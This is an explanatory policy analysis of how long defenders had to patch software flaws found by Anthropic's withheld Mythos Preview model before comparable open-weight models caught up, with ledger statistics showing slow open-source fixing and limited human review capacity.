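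Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back their models or publishing the parameters later. Researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities before any model has them, so that preparation starts earlier. Toner admits that the buffer might be too short if AI advances very fast, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much more dangerous. She also excludes contests at the frontier, such as a race between the United States and China for the most capable AI, because preparing for an older capability does not counter a rival's newest one.

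Most estimates put the cyber lag at four to seven months, so the buffer that began with Mythos Preview would have run out between August and early November 2026. It seems to have lasted at least until October, when GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model that Epoch AI assessed, was still behind Mythos Preview. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar skills, so Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview delayed attackers only as long as other companies' safeguards also worked.

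Six or seven months should be enough to repair any one flaw, but the number of flaws made the work difficult. Software makers normally get 90 days before the finder makes a flaw public, and the serious ones that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average.

### What was repaired

Companies that repaired their own software did best. According to Anthropic, by late May the initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, and Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Another Anthropic tool, which uses a weaker model already on sale, helped business customers fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By October, Glasswing's partners had reported finding at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. CNA does not say how many of those they fixed, and the numbers come from a survey of a limited number of partners.

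Open-source software fared much worse. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down. By November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings of all severities. It lists some of them in a public ledger, which VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analysed. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and its researcher Patrick Garrity has criticised Glasswing since it began. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the breakdown.

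| Status in Anthropic's public ledger, 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, no fix recorded | 4,866 |
| Duplicate of another finding | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Confirmed but not yet reported | 193 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Total in the ledger | 7,349 |

Only 15 of the 217 fixes had appeared since 8 September. At that pace, fixing the 4,866 outstanding flaws would take about 49 years. Nobody expects the pace to stay that low, but it shows that the length of the buffer mattered little compared with the number of people available to fix the flaws.

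Checking candidate flaws was also slow. In October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 and manually reviewed about 6,000, and that its human capacity to confirm them was the bottleneck. Even if it had stopped looking for new flaws that day, checking the rest at the same rate would have taken around two years, several times the lag. A longer buffer would mostly have added to the backlog of unchecked candidates.

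The ledger misses repairs to the partners' own products, and Anthropic says some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Some duplicates may be flaws that someone else had already found and repaired.

The ledger may also overstate how much is left to repair. Of 34 Anthropic reports on curl, a program that transfers data for many other programs, the maintainer rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low in severity, and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic claims that 94.2 percent of the findings its reviewers have checked are real, but the reviewers may have started with the most promising ones, and curl is unusually well tested, so neither figure is a good guide to the rest. Help Net Security reports that in an earlier sample, only one of the eight flaws that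 Mythos Preview rated critical kept that rating after outside review.

By VulnCheck's count, attackers have so far used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. Most of the flaws may never have been very dangerous, or the buffer may have been working, since few attackers had a comparable model. The count is consistent with both explanations.

Some repairs protect against many unknown flaws at once. Anthropic used Claude to search 25 open-source projects for code that was exposed to strangers unnecessarily. After one of its reports, OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to distant computers, put about 20 percent of its code out of reach of users who had not yet proved their identity, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. The change helps even before anyone finds and checks the individual flaws in that code.

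These repairs give the United States no lasting edge over China, because Chinese users of Firefox and OpenSSH get them too. They would also close any flaws that American intelligence agencies hoped to use. Still, unlike the atomic monopoly, this lead produced a benefit that will remain after a follower catches up.

A security fix protects users only once they install it. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox from fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. An attacker with an open-weight model can therefore learn about a flaw from its fix, without being able to find the flaw unaided. For those flaws, the time available to defenders is the delay between publishing a fix and installing it, however far behind the follower's model may be.
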